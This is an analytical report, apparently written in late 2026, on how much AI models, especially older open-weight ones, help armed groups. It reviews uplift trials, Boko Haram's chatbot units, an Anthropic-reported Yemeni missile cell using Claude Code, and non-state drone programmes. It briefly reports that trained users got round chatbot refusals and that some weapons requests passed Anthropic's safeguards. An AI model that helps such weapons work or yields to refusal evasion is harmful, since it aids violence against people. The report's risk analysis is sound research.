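Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested what they could do if someone altered them for misuse. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas that worried the company most in a release of this kind. They compared these copies with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous capability.

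The altered copies still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April and had already judged to be below its threshold for "High" capability in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the larger of the two models did not reach that threshold even when trained with the company's own advanced systems, which few attackers could match. On most of the biology tests, another open model was already as good or nearly as good. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the models.

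This approach suits open models much better than counting refusals, because testers assume that someone will alter the model and estimate how harmful the altered version could be. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the launch depended on the result. It also based part of its reassurance on a comparison of gpt-oss with open models already available, which would miss a slow rise in what all open models can do.

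Such a rise has since happened. By February 2026 an open model small enough to run on a powerful home computer roughly matched o3 in general ability, and by the autumn GLM-5.3 was close in cyber skills to a closed model a year newer than o3. OpenAI's reassuring finding was about two models in 2025. It does not extend to the open models of late 2026, and it never covered conventional weapons or military planning.

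The joint UK and US test of Kimi K3 also covered only cyberattacks. A worst-case study of how much a current open model could help with drone engineering or planning a raid would be more useful for judging what armed groups could do with one.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by running a randomized trial, as in medicine. They assign volunteers at random to two groups and give everyone the same task, but let only one group use the model. Random assignment spreads skill and motivation fairly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model.

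*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They spent up to eight weeks on a series of practical tasks, working alone and without guidance. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone received training in laboratory safety and in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups. Both groups could read online forums but not post questions.

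There was reason to expect the models to help. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of specialists on written troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to a researcher who worked on the trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026).

In the study *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, four of the 77 participants in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four (P = 0.759).

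So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough calculation from the nine completions gives a 95% range for the models' effect on the odds of finishing, from an 80% reduction to a tripling. The result is good evidence that a chatbot does not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, since over 90% of those who had one still did not finish, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller gains.

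*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports that the group with models had more success on 16 of 17 smaller measures. This positive trend was not statistically significant, and the 16 results are not independent evidence because the same people attempted all the steps. Still, small gains at many steps are what we would expect if the compounding argument is right. Only nine people finished, too few for the trial to show whether such gains add up.

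*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested work done entirely on a computer, had a very different result. Beginners with access to language models reached an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for beginners who had only the internet. The two studies used different tasks, so physical work may not fully explain the difference. But the contrast fits the idea that models help more with questions that text or code can answer than with skills people have to practise. If that holds for weapons, a model would help more with software than with assembly, as Matt Smith found when building a drone.

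The laboratory trial used closed models, but its results are also relevant to older open ones. Its models dated from mid-2025 and had no safety classifiers, the filters that would have blocked some answers. The participants therefore had help roughly as good as, or slightly better than, what a group might have got in early 2026 by running an open model on one good computer.

The participants also differed from an armed group in that they worked alone and could use the study's computers only during its sessions. Members of an insurgent workshop can learn from one another for years. Those advantages would improve the workshop's results with or without a model, so they don't show whether the uplift from a model would be larger or smaller. A trained engineer might gain more than a beginner because they know what to ask and can spot wrong answers, or less because they already know most of what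 the model could explain.

### No such trial for military tasks

No published trial appears to have compared people with and without a language model on a conventional military task, such as preparing a drone, planning an ambush or finding an enemy position. Holder's work on drone software came closest, but it compared models against one professional.

Researchers could replace attack tasks with harmless ones, such as asking beginners to fly a hobby drone through a set course in wind, or asking former soldiers to plan the delivery of relief supplies across difficult terrain. One group could have manuals and a search engine, a second could have those and a model, and a third could have a human instructor, since that is the real alternative to a model for many armed groups. The trial would need to use an open model of known age running on ordinary equipment to answer the question about older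 models.

The number of volunteers depends on how large a gain the researchers want to detect. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

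| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 5% | 17% | About 100 |
| 70% | 75% | About 1,250 |

The middle row uses the gain from the computer-based biology study. Active Site's trial, with about 76 people in each group, was slightly too small to detect even that gain reliably. The bottom row uses the five-percentage-point improvement that could raise an operation's chance of success from 17% to 24% if it applied at all five stages. Detecting it would take about 16 times as many people as Active Site recruited. Recording how long people took, as well as whether they succeeded, would probably reduce that number, and GAO's findings suggest that a model's help would be easiest to see in the time people take.

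## What armed groups have been found doing with AI models

Nobody has run a trial to measure how much a model helps with a military task, so the closest evidence comes from the armed groups. Most of it dates from the second half of 2026. Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram provide insiders' accounts, but these depend on memory. Anthropic's records show what people asked a model to do, but they cover only Anthropic's service and stop when the company closed those people's accounts.

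### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s and now consists of two rival factions, JAS and the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's global network. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people, according to *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals.

Juelich had worked on the movement for almost a decade before she published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* on 10 July 2026. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she explains that she needed that time to build trust because former members rarely talk about this subject. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people in north-eastern Nigeria. ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical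 specialists.

Former members of both factions said they had used AI before, during and after attacks. They asked chatbots to help plan operations, identify captured equipment, find out why a weapon had stopped working, organise supplies and keep communications secure. When trenches around military bases stopped ISWAP's motorcycles, its commanders asked AI how to cross them. After an attack, members described what had gone wrong and asked what to change. Some said AI had helped them make more powerful bombs and better armed drones.

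Much of this is work that headquarters staff do in a regular army. One former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men and lost 60, and that AI had helped it learn that 20 were sometimes enough. Experienced commanders might have reached that conclusion from those losses alone, but AI may still have helped them find an alternative sooner or persuaded them to try it.

Both factions set up specialist units to handle the questions. ASIS says each unit had between five and 20 people. According to HSToday, the units worked behind the front line, managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several services, trained commanders and turned the chatbots' answers into advice. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who sent back the answers.

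Fishman expects AI to raise the minimum level of capability by letting unskilled people do skilled work. In Boko Haram, AI seems to have worked more like a small office of advisers, which better fits the argument about scarce engineers and analysts. Central control helps the group because a few trained people can learn to ask good questions, notice some of the wrong answers and keep careless fighters off the internet. HSToday reports that this arrangement makes the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. But the capability also depends on a few people, laptops and accounts, which an enemy can capture or cut off.

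Foreign jihadists, including Islamic State operatives, taught selected commanders how to use the chatbots. Some 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across ISWAP's territory attended one session. The trainers brought laptops, set up accounts and gave help afterwards. JAS members described similar training from different contacts. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that the laptops came with software to encrypt data and hide the user's connection. Juelich infers that the Islamic State has probably trained its other affiliates too, since it usually spreads technical skills across its network. That is plausible, but her interviews cover only the Nigerian groups.

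The members also described limits. The chatbots sometimes refused requests, although trained users said they could often get round the refusals. Few people had access, and the units depended on outsiders for equipment and payments. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the factions' use of AI remained conventional.

### How far to trust the interviews

Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026. According to ADF Magazine, the people she interviewed were last involved with the groups in 2024, so they were recalling events at least several months old, and often more than a year old. People find it easier to remember that a new tool helped them than to remember how they would have managed without it. The interviewees may also have forgotten bad answers that nobody acted on.

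Former members also have reasons to slant their accounts. Someone who helped build bombs might prefer to attribute the work to a foreign trainer or an AI model. Others may have repeated what they heard about the AI units, since most fighters could not use the tools themselves. Including commanders and technical specialists reduces the risk of hearsay, because they were more likely to have seen the units at work.

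It is reasonable to accept that ISWAP and JAS both organised their use of AI and found it helpful. The strongest evidence is that members of both factions gave this account. The factions are rivals and got their training through different contacts, so they are unlikely to have agreed on a story. The details are also mundane, such as who paid for the subscriptions, and people seldom invent such details to impress an interviewer.

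How much AI helped is much less certain. Juelich stops short of claiming that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible, but a passage ASIS quotes from the study appears to go further. According to that passage, improvements in recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communication reinforced one another and "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks" that no single improvement could have made possible. The two accounts are compatible if the drone attacks also depended on things other than AI, such as foreign trainers and the drones themselves, but then it is hard to say how much AI contributed.

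Comparing AI with Boko Haram's best alternative is especially hard here because help from AI and help from people arrived together. A commander who attended a training session came home with a laptop and a contact in the Islamic State. If that commander's next attack went better, the reason could have been the chatbot, the contact's advice or something another commander had said at the session. But foreign experts visited only occasionally, and a chatbot could answer questions between visits.

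Records of attacks could help separate these effects. Commanders received training at different times, so researchers could compare how attacks changed in each area after its commanders were trained with how they changed over the same period in areas still waiting. If the factions learned to attack with smaller units by using AI, their attacking forces and losses should have shrunk first in the trained areas. The comparison would still combine the effect of the chatbots with that of the trainers, but it would show whether the two together made a difference. AI companies could also search their old logs for the accounts that former members described.

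*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* draws on outside research by Broekaert and Webber on AI-assisted plots and notes that evidence of better attack outcomes "remains limited". Many of those plots involved individuals or small cells, so they are a poor guide to an insurgency with thousands of past attacks to learn from.

In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated. Its example from ISWAP was editing videos and written messages. But if the former members Juelich interviewed are right, ISWAP had by then been training commanders to use AI for about two years. Because outsiders can miss this kind of activity, the lack of public evidence about other groups is weak evidence that they aren't doing the same.

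### The missile project in northern Yemen

Anthropic found the Yemeni cell by investigating activity on its own service, so this case does not depend on anyone's memory. The company described the cell on 10 September 2026 as GTG-87001, one of the codes it gives to people who misuse its models. The cell was working on three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of over 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design.

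The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing software, another doing research and a third checking the first one's work. Anthropic compares this to a manager dividing work within a small engineering team. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all.

The cell got as far as test-firing a guided rocket. Anthropic says the test appears to have failed, because members returned to Claude within hours to ask why it had gone wrong. The company has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts it could link to the cell and shared information with public and private partners.

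One failed test is weak evidence of how good the software was. New rockets often fail, even for governments with large budgets, and the fault may have been in the hardware. The cell's quick return to Claude is more informative. A group without engineers might otherwise have needed weeks to interpret the failure, or learned nothing from it. If the model's explanation was right, the cell could have prepared for another attempt much sooner. Nobody outside the cell knows whether the explanation was right, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only part of the programme.

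The Yemeni case supports the claim that a model can do work that a group lacks the people to do, but it is weaker support for the claim that a model can turn beginners into weapon makers. Anthropic says that in its weapons-development cases, the people involved already had the hardware and knew how to use it. The Yemeni cell lacked programmers. A group with programmers but no rocket would have gained much less from the model.

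Closing the accounts did not undo the help the cell had already received, because the cell had built simulation tools that work offline without Claude. The developer of a closed model can cut off a user's access, but software the model has already written is as hard to recall as published weights. The difference between open and closed models therefore matters most for a group that still needs help, for instance to find out why its last test failed.

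Anthropic places the cell in northern Yemen but does not attribute it to the Houthis. Akash Shah makes that connection in GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), noting that the Houthis control the area. They have the strongest motive and their own missile forces, so Shah may well be right. But location alone does not show whether the members were Houthi engineers, contractors or foreigners working beside them. This matters for judging uplift because it affects what help the cell could have had without Claude.

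Shah knows of no earlier public case this large in which a non-state group used a commercial AI product instead of engineers to make its ballistic missiles better. That fairly describes what the cell was trying to do, but it is unknown whether any missile became more accurate or flew further.

The only other case in Anthropic's report that resembles a non-state weapons project comes from Russia. Anthropic labels the small team involved GTG-27005 and thinks it was probably freelance. From mid-May 2026, the team used Claude to write software for a swarm of FPV drones meant to attack without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real electronics. Anthropic does not describe any use in combat.

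The Russian team was not an armed group, although Shah counts it alongside the Yemeni cell as evidence that non-state groups in separate conflicts are using AI to make up for missing specialists. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the team did only ordinary freelance work. The team claimed to have funding from Russian state bodies, including the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this. The case is better evidence of what a few skilled programmers can attempt than of what insurgents can. Anthropic's other four weapons cases involved people in China or Russia working in areas such as procurement and electronic warfare, and none involved an insurgency.

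### Traces of open models

The Boko Haram members named six tools, which Small Wars Journal (2026) lists as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. All six are hosted services. But DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's messaging apps, ran at the time on the company's open-weight Llama models. Members therefore probably used open-weight models, although through services whose owners could see their questions and close their accounts. Reports on the study do not separate the answers by service, so it's impossible to tell whether DeepSeek and Meta AI were as useful as the others.

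Nobody in these accounts describes running a model privately. A company's logs could not reveal private use, but interviews could, because a member of an AI unit would know whether the unit had its own model. The Islamic State's trainers cared enough about secrecy to supply encrypted laptops, but they still set up accounts with American and Chinese companies. In 2024, at least, they seem to have valued convenience and quality over the privacy that Hadley thinks makes open models attractive.

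The evidence from the Islamic State's wider following consists mostly of online remarks, such as some supporters' advice to run models locally. Broekaert and Clarke found no proof that this talk had carried over into attacks. Online supporters are often not members, and recommending a tool is easier than using one to plan a raid. Still, their remarks show that people around the organisation know about private models, so lack of awareness is unlikely to prevent the use of such models for long.

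The suggestion that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, used open models for its drones is weaker still, because it is inferred from the group's use of armed drones. A group can learn to arm a commercial drone from an experienced fighter, from videos or by trial and error, so having armed drones doesn't show that JNIM consulted a language model, let alone an open one. A captured computer or a defector's account would be far better evidence.

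The clearest example of locally run models in the Sahel comes from the government side of that war. Anthropic reports that a consultant in Bamako used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs entirely on the service's premises with local models, one of which writes reports on individual phone numbers. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system kept working. A Chinese military researcher in the same report also ran a private model alongside Claude.

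In both cases the user had a private model and still used a closed one for help building software. In Mali the local model then did the routine work of summarising records. An armed group could divide its work the same way, using a hosted model for hard engineering and a private one for everyday questions it wanted to keep secret. But both users had more money and technical support than most insurgents.

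Even when someone is found to have used an open model's hosted service, the answers may have come from a closed model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, a closed model, and presented the answers as coming from its own open-weight model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period.

### Comparing the chatbots of 2024 with open models now

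The Boko Haram study is relevant to older open models mainly because, ASIS reports, most of the use it describes was in 2024. If chatbots from that year were useful to an insurgency, and open models have since overtaken them, then open models well behind the best current models should be useful too.

The dates are somewhat uncertain. HSToday reports that members described training sessions up to 2025, which is hard to reconcile with everyone having left in 2024. Some may have left later or heard about the last sessions from others. DeepSeek's chatbot also became widely known outside China only in January 2025. The comparison should therefore allow for some use of models from the first half of 2025.

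Two open models can represent what is available now. The Qwen model from February 2026 can run on a strong home computer, while Kimi K3, from July 2026, needs data-centre equipment. If an open model is estimated to lag closed models by a certain number of months, it has probably caught up with any closed model released more than that many months before it.

| Newest closed model the members might have used | Months before the Qwen model | Months before Kimi K3 |
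|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 20 | 25 |
| December 2024 | 14 | 19 |
| June 2025 | 8 | 13 |

The Qwen model was estimated to lag closed models by about ten months, so it had probably overtaken those from 2024 but perhaps not those from June 2025. Kimi K3 trailed by about three months on a general index and five to six months on the simulated cyberattack, so it was well ahead of every model in the table.

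On Epoch AI's index, the Qwen model scored about 145, roughly matching OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. At a trend of 14 points a year, the best closed model of December 2024, four months before o3, would have scored nearly five points lower than o3, or around 141. That is the bottom of the Qwen model's uncertainty range. This estimate comes from a trend rather than a test, but it agrees with the comparison in months.

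In early 2026, an open model that runs on one good computer probably had at least as much general ability as the best chatbots that Boko Haram could have used in 2024. That model would be about ten months old today, and stronger open models have appeared since.

General scores may overstate how well small models answer questions that depend on specific facts. These models can reason well, but they have less room to store facts. Much of what the former members described depended on such facts, such as what a captured piece of equipment was and how to maintain it. A large closed model from 2024 might answer such a question correctly where a small open model from 2026 gives a made-up answer. Kimi K3 and the other large open models should have much less of this problem, but they are harder to run privately. A small model could search the web for the facts it lacks, but its user would then need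 a connection and would leave more traces.

The same reasoning does not apply to the missile project. The Yemeni cell relied on Claude models available between December 2025 and August 2026 to write, run and correct software over many sessions. An open model from 2024 or early 2025 would have been much worse at this. Even Kimi K3 was far behind Opus 5 at writing software to hit a parked vehicle. The evidence suggests that older open models can give an insurgency the advice that chatbots gave Boko Haram, but it does not yet show that they can do the work of its programmers.

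The interviews leave unclear how much the chatbots of 2024 helped Boko Haram's commanders, so matching those chatbots doesn't prove that an open model is useful. The chatbots may have saved the commanders a great deal of trial and error, in which case older open models could probably do the same for another group. But if the commanders mostly got advice that their own veterans or foreign trainers would have given them, an open model of equal quality would add just as little.

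### Access, language and ease of use

Boko Haram's units needed a connection and a working account to use a hosted chatbot, but no powerful computer. A private model needs no account, and no connection once the unit has downloaded it or received it on a drive, but it does need suitable hardware and reliable electricity. The trainers supplied laptops, and most laptops can run only models smaller and weaker than the Qwen model. Keeping a desktop computer running in a forest camp that moves to avoid air strikes would be awkward, but the group could put the machine in a town and pass questions to it, as ordinary fighters already pass questions up to the AI units.

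Setting up a private model takes some skill, but only once. A trainer who can deliver a laptop with working accounts could deliver one with a model already installed. The Islamic State has shown that it can reach commanders across ISWAP's territory and help them afterwards, so the people and routes needed to spread a private model seem to exist, at least for Islamic State affiliates. A group without such a network would have to find its own expert.

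Language could be a bigger obstacle than the dated scores suggest, because most of the tests behind them are in English. Many people in north-eastern Nigeria speak Hausa or Kanuri. Developers have much less training text for these languages, and small models tend to lose more quality than large ones in such languages. English is Nigeria's official language, so a specialist unit could probably find someone to translate. The loss of quality would matter more if ordinary fighters had to use the model themselves.

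Hosted chatbots are also easier to use than a bare model. One former member told Juelich that they could type a question "or use your voice". Companies add and maintain features such as voice input, web search and the ability to read photographs. Free programs offer versions of these for private models, but somebody has to install and maintain them. A commander under pressure may prefer a hosted chatbot that works immediately, even if it is slightly riskier.

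Hosted services also improve without any effort from the user. A unit that opened a ChatGPT account in 2024 and still has it in December 2026 now gets a much better model. An armed group today would be choosing between an older open model and the latest hosted one, so it has no reason to switch just because open models have passed the chatbots of 2024. CSIS expects terrorist organisations to rely on whatever is widely available, including commercial models and open-source tools.

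Armed groups will have more reason to switch to open models if companies get better at keeping them out. Anthropic introduced new filters for weapons work after investigating its cases, and other AI companies say their safeguards have improved since 2024. But when Anthropic shut down a service that resold its models to researchers in countries it does not serve, the operator was back within days. That operator ran a business with technical staff, whereas an armed group's AI unit in a camp might have to wait for the next visit from abroad to regain access.

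For a group that otherwise relies on manuals and occasional visits from a trainer, an older open model could offer roughly the help that former Boko Haram members remember getting. If the group can still reach a current hosted chatbot, the older model would add privacy and guaranteed access, but its answers would usually be worse. So far, the known groups seem to have managed with hosted services.

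## How Hezbollah, the Houthis and the Islamic State built up their drones

Armed groups were using drones as weapons years before chatbots were available. Haugstvedt (2024), in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, identified 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups, most of them against military and other hard targets. Fishman expects AI to help most with a different kind of attack, on people who cannot defend themselves. If the groups got this far without AI, an older open model would have to improve on an already high level of capability.

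ICCT's *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East*, by Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault, examines five groups that kept up drone programmes for years and finds that they differed in pace, methods and strategy. Three of them are useful to compare because they had different sources of supply. The Islamic State had no state sponsor and bought consumer drones. The Houthis assemble drones in Yemen with extensive help from Iran. Hezbollah also relied on Iran for a long time, but in 2026 it fought largely with small drones from the civilian market.

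### The Islamic State's consumer drones

According to Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018), a network of companies began buying drone-related components for the Islamic State in October 2014. Rassler thinks these first orders were probably for a project to counter the drones that the United States and others were flying over the group. By 2015, its fighters were recording their own drone flights on printed forms that included a box for bombing missions.

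In October 2016 a bomb hidden in an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the drone. By the following spring the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations forces, recalled a day in early 2017 when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi campaign nearly came to a halt. At one point 12 were overhead, and the troops below could only shoot at them with small arms.

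Military officials believed that these attacks killed more than a dozen people. The number of injuries is less certain. Rassler writes of dozens, but a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten victims a day. At that rate, the hospital would have received about 280 that month, though the surgeon may have been describing the worst days. The attacks seem to have done more to frighten and delay people than to kill them.

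The Islamic State bought its equipment from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers handled many of the known purchases through businesses in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. In December 2015 a drone strike in Syria killed one of them, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates. The group's bombing campaign nevertheless peaked more than a year later. Investigators traced nine drones recovered in Iraq to sellers outside the brothers' network, so the group probably had other buyers.

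Holding territory also helped. The group could work in captured factories, and a central authority set standards for its weapons and collected reports from drone teams in different provinces. Its drone staff came from several countries, and it asked engineers and scientists for help through channels on the messaging service Telegram. A language model could now answer some of those questions. But Rassler quotes a description of the group's main modification to its drones as something a "sophisticated high schooler could put together", which suggests that a shortage of engineering advice didn't limit the programme.

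Reported drone sightings had fallen to seven a month by September 2017. The coalition had tried to keep commercial drones out of the sky over Mosul, and the Pentagon was testing lasers and nets. By then the Islamic State had also lost Mosul and was losing Raqqa. Rassler considers control of territory critical to the programme's growth, so losing it probably did more to end the campaign than any anti-drone device.

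Chatbots played no part in this, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, five years after the campaign had collapsed. Ordinary software did contribute. It steadies a consumer quadcopter in the air, so flying one takes much less skill than flying an older model aircraft. Fishman thinks AI will spread skill in much the same way, but drone manufacturers had already done some of this with conventional software.

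### The Houthis' imported parts and local assembly

In 2014 the Houthis had ageing Soviet-era missiles. Shipments their opponents seized in 2025 showed that they had at least ten missile types, according to The National (2026). Their drones developed over the same period. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, examined one in the United Arab Emirates in February 2017, and its report *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* describes it as a rudimentary first-generation model. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* says that in January 2022 the Houthis claimed an attack on Abu Dhabi's airport that combined drones with ballistic missiles.

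The Houthis' campaign against shipping began in late 2023. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, in its *Final report* (2025), verified at least 25 attacks on merchant ships after September 2024. In July 2025 the Houthis sank two ships in separate attacks, killing several people. Their leader claimed 1,679 attacks with missiles, drones and boats since November 2023, but that figure covers a longer period than the Panel's count and includes the whole campaign in support of Gaza.

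The economic damage was very large relative to the number of ships hit. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by 70%, and the average cost of transporting a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024. Drones caused only part of this, because the Houthis also used missiles and rocket-propelled grenades. Shipping companies were also reacting to the risk of an attack, and even a fairly inaccurate weapon can create that risk if a group keeps firing it.

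Iran has been the most important supplier. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* draws on more than 800 missile and drone components seized in 2024 and 2025, and finds that the Houthis continued to receive Iranian-origin equipment. The National reports that some weapons arrived in parts labelled with codes. The labels presumably made assembly easier. If so, Iran had already done much of the work that a group might otherwise need an engineer or a chatbot to do.

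The Houthis also buy drone parts on the commercial market. A UN report covered by Trends MENA in early 2022 found that they assembled most of their drone types in their own territory, using critical components from companies in Europe and Asia. In March 2025 their opponents intercepted commercial Chinese drone components at the border with Oman, according to Long War Journal's *Yemeni officials seize weapons sent to Houthis* (2025). The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* adds that some of the traders who carry such goods may not know the goods are illicit.

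The Houthis kept launching drones and missiles despite bombing and blockade. American and Israeli aircraft struck Houthi positions, ports and airfields, and in June 2025 Yemeni government forces seized 750 tons of weapons and equipment. When the Security Council renewed its sanctions in 2025, France regretted that the text left out tighter controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, according to the United Nations.

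The Houthis have since grown stronger. Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen's Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026) reports that a rapid advance gave them control of the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea. In November 2026 UN experts found that they were making and assembling more weapons locally from commercial components, according to Khabar News Agency's *UN Panel of Experts Report* (2026). The agency is hostile to the Houthis, but its summary agrees with the earlier findings. Four days later the Security Council unanimously agreed on measures to halt Houthi drone and missile production, according to Kossaify's *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile production* (2026).

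AI appears in this record only as a suspicion. OECD's *Yemeni Authorities Seize Drone Components Destined for Houthi-Controlled Areas* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classed a shipment of about 3,000 electronic parts as an "AI hazard" because somebody might build them into AI-enabled drones. Nobody had found any AI in the shipment, and the same reasoning would apply to many electronic goods.

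The UN panel did not mention AI in 2025, but this is weak evidence that the Houthis did not use it, because the panel had no arms expert when it wrote its report and did not analyse the weapons in detail. The cell in northern Yemen that used Claude was working on rockets and missiles, so its use of Claude would not explain the Houthis' drones even if it belonged to the group. Its known activity also came after the main attacks on shipping. AI may have helped Houthi drone engineers recently, but it cannot account for most of what they had achieved by 2025.

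### Hezbollah's move to small drones

Iran has supplied drones to Hezbollah as well as to the Houthis, according to Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots*. In 2022 Hezbollah's then leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said the group had long been producing its own. ABC News' *The threat Israel didn't foresee* reported that it still seemed to depend on parts from Western countries. In July 2024 police in Spain and Germany arrested four people on suspicion of supplying such parts. That October a large Hezbollah attack drone hit a dining hall at an Israeli army base, killing four soldiers and injuring more than 50 people.

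The small FPV drones came into use more gradually. Hezbollah first claimed an attack with one on 5 December 2023, according to ITIC's *Hezbollah Uses First Person View Drones Against Israel*. ITIC is an Israeli research centre. The Institute for the Study of War, in *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026), puts the start at June 2024 and agrees that use on any scale came only after that autumn's war. Fighting resumed on 2 March 2026. The Insider's *An unmanned army* compares the two periods of fighting:

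| Attacks by Hezbollah | October–November 2024 | March–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drones, inside Lebanon | 0 | 214 (21% of attacks there) |
| Other one-way attack drones, inside Lebanon | 21 (6%) | 244 (24%) |
| FPV drones, on Israeli territory | 0 | 16 (1%) |
| Other one-way attack drones, on Israeli territory | 176 (14%) | 343 (31%) |

The second period was longer, so the percentages are a better guide than the totals. The growth is clear, but its exact size is uncertain because other counts differ. Alma Center's *Hezbollah's Ongoing Effort to Build Up Its Drone Force* recorded 637 drone attacks between 17 April and 20 June, out of 1,163 attacks of all kinds, and reported that most of the drone attacks relied on FPV drones. That would mean at least 319 FPV attacks in nine weeks, well above The Insider's 230 for five months. Alma, another Israeli centre, may classify drones differently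 or rely more on Hezbollah's own claims.

Most of the attacks killed nobody, and there was perhaps one death for every several dozen. Cable-guided FPV drones killed at least ten Israeli soldiers and a civilian between April and early June, according to DroneXL (2026). But the Institute for the Study of War found that FPV drones caused most of the Israeli army's deaths in Lebanon between the April ceasefire and mid-June. The drones also restricted the army's movements and led many units to operate at night, but they did not force it to withdraw.

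Hezbollah seems to have turned to small drones in large part out of necessity. The fall of the Assad government in December 2024 cut its main smuggling route through Syria, and its rocket and missile stock had shrunk from roughly 100,000 in 2023 to 25,000. Small drones cost a few hundred dollars each, and the group adapts civilian products, mainly Chinese ones, in workshops across Lebanon, according to Alma Center's *Hezbollah's FPV Explosive Drone Threat*. ITIC also credits Iranian knowledge, Hezbollah's experience in the Syrian civil war and its study of how Russian and Ukrainian forces fight.

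The Israeli army estimated that Hezbollah had about 100 qualified drone operators and had trained the vast majority of them between the ceasefire of November 2024 and March 2026, according to ch10.co.il's *100 Operators, Less Than 10 Eliminated*. A Ukrainian operator needs three to five weeks of training, so a group with drones, instructors and 15 months of relative quiet could have trained far more than 100. The Institute for the Study of War expects Hezbollah to train many more if it has the time.

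Israel was slow to respond, although its army could also learn from the war in Ukraine. Fabian writes in *Fatal Hezbollah attack exposes gaps in IDF preparedness for first-person view drones* that the army began looking for defences against cable-guided drones only during the current war. The military analyst David Gendelman told The Insider that the army had spent years writing recommendations based on Ukraine's experience and had adopted almost none of them. Hezbollah could start with a few drones and pilots, while the army had to equip and retrain units everywhere.

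Israel has since tested more than 100 countermeasures, according to Crissy's *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops in Lebanon* (2026). It has also issued nets and shotguns and killed some Hezbollah operators and commanders. The group's attacks declined after the agreement of 26 June, but a drone seriously wounded three Israeli soldiers in August. A drone launched in late September hurt nobody, and Israel bombed launch sites in response, according to Naharnet's *Israel says Hezbollah launched drone at its forces overnight* (2026). Gendelman expects Israel's defences to neutralise most, but not all, of the threat over time.

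Public accounts of how Hezbollah built and flies its FPV drones do not mention it using AI. The Institute for the Study of War mentions AI only as one of Israel's advantages. It describes Hezbollah's strikes as a slow process run by people, in which one drone finds a target, a commander approves the strike and a pilot flies another drone into the target. Vision models now do part of the pilot's job on some drones in Ukraine, but there is no public sign that Hezbollah has copied this.

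### Sponsors, markets and practice compared

| Contribution | Islamic State, 2014–17 | Houthis, to 2026 | Hezbollah's FPV drones, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State sponsor | None | Large: Iranian equipment and parts | Some: Iranian knowledge and technology |
| Civilian market | Large: consumer drones | Large: parts from Europe and Asia | Large: mostly Chinese products |
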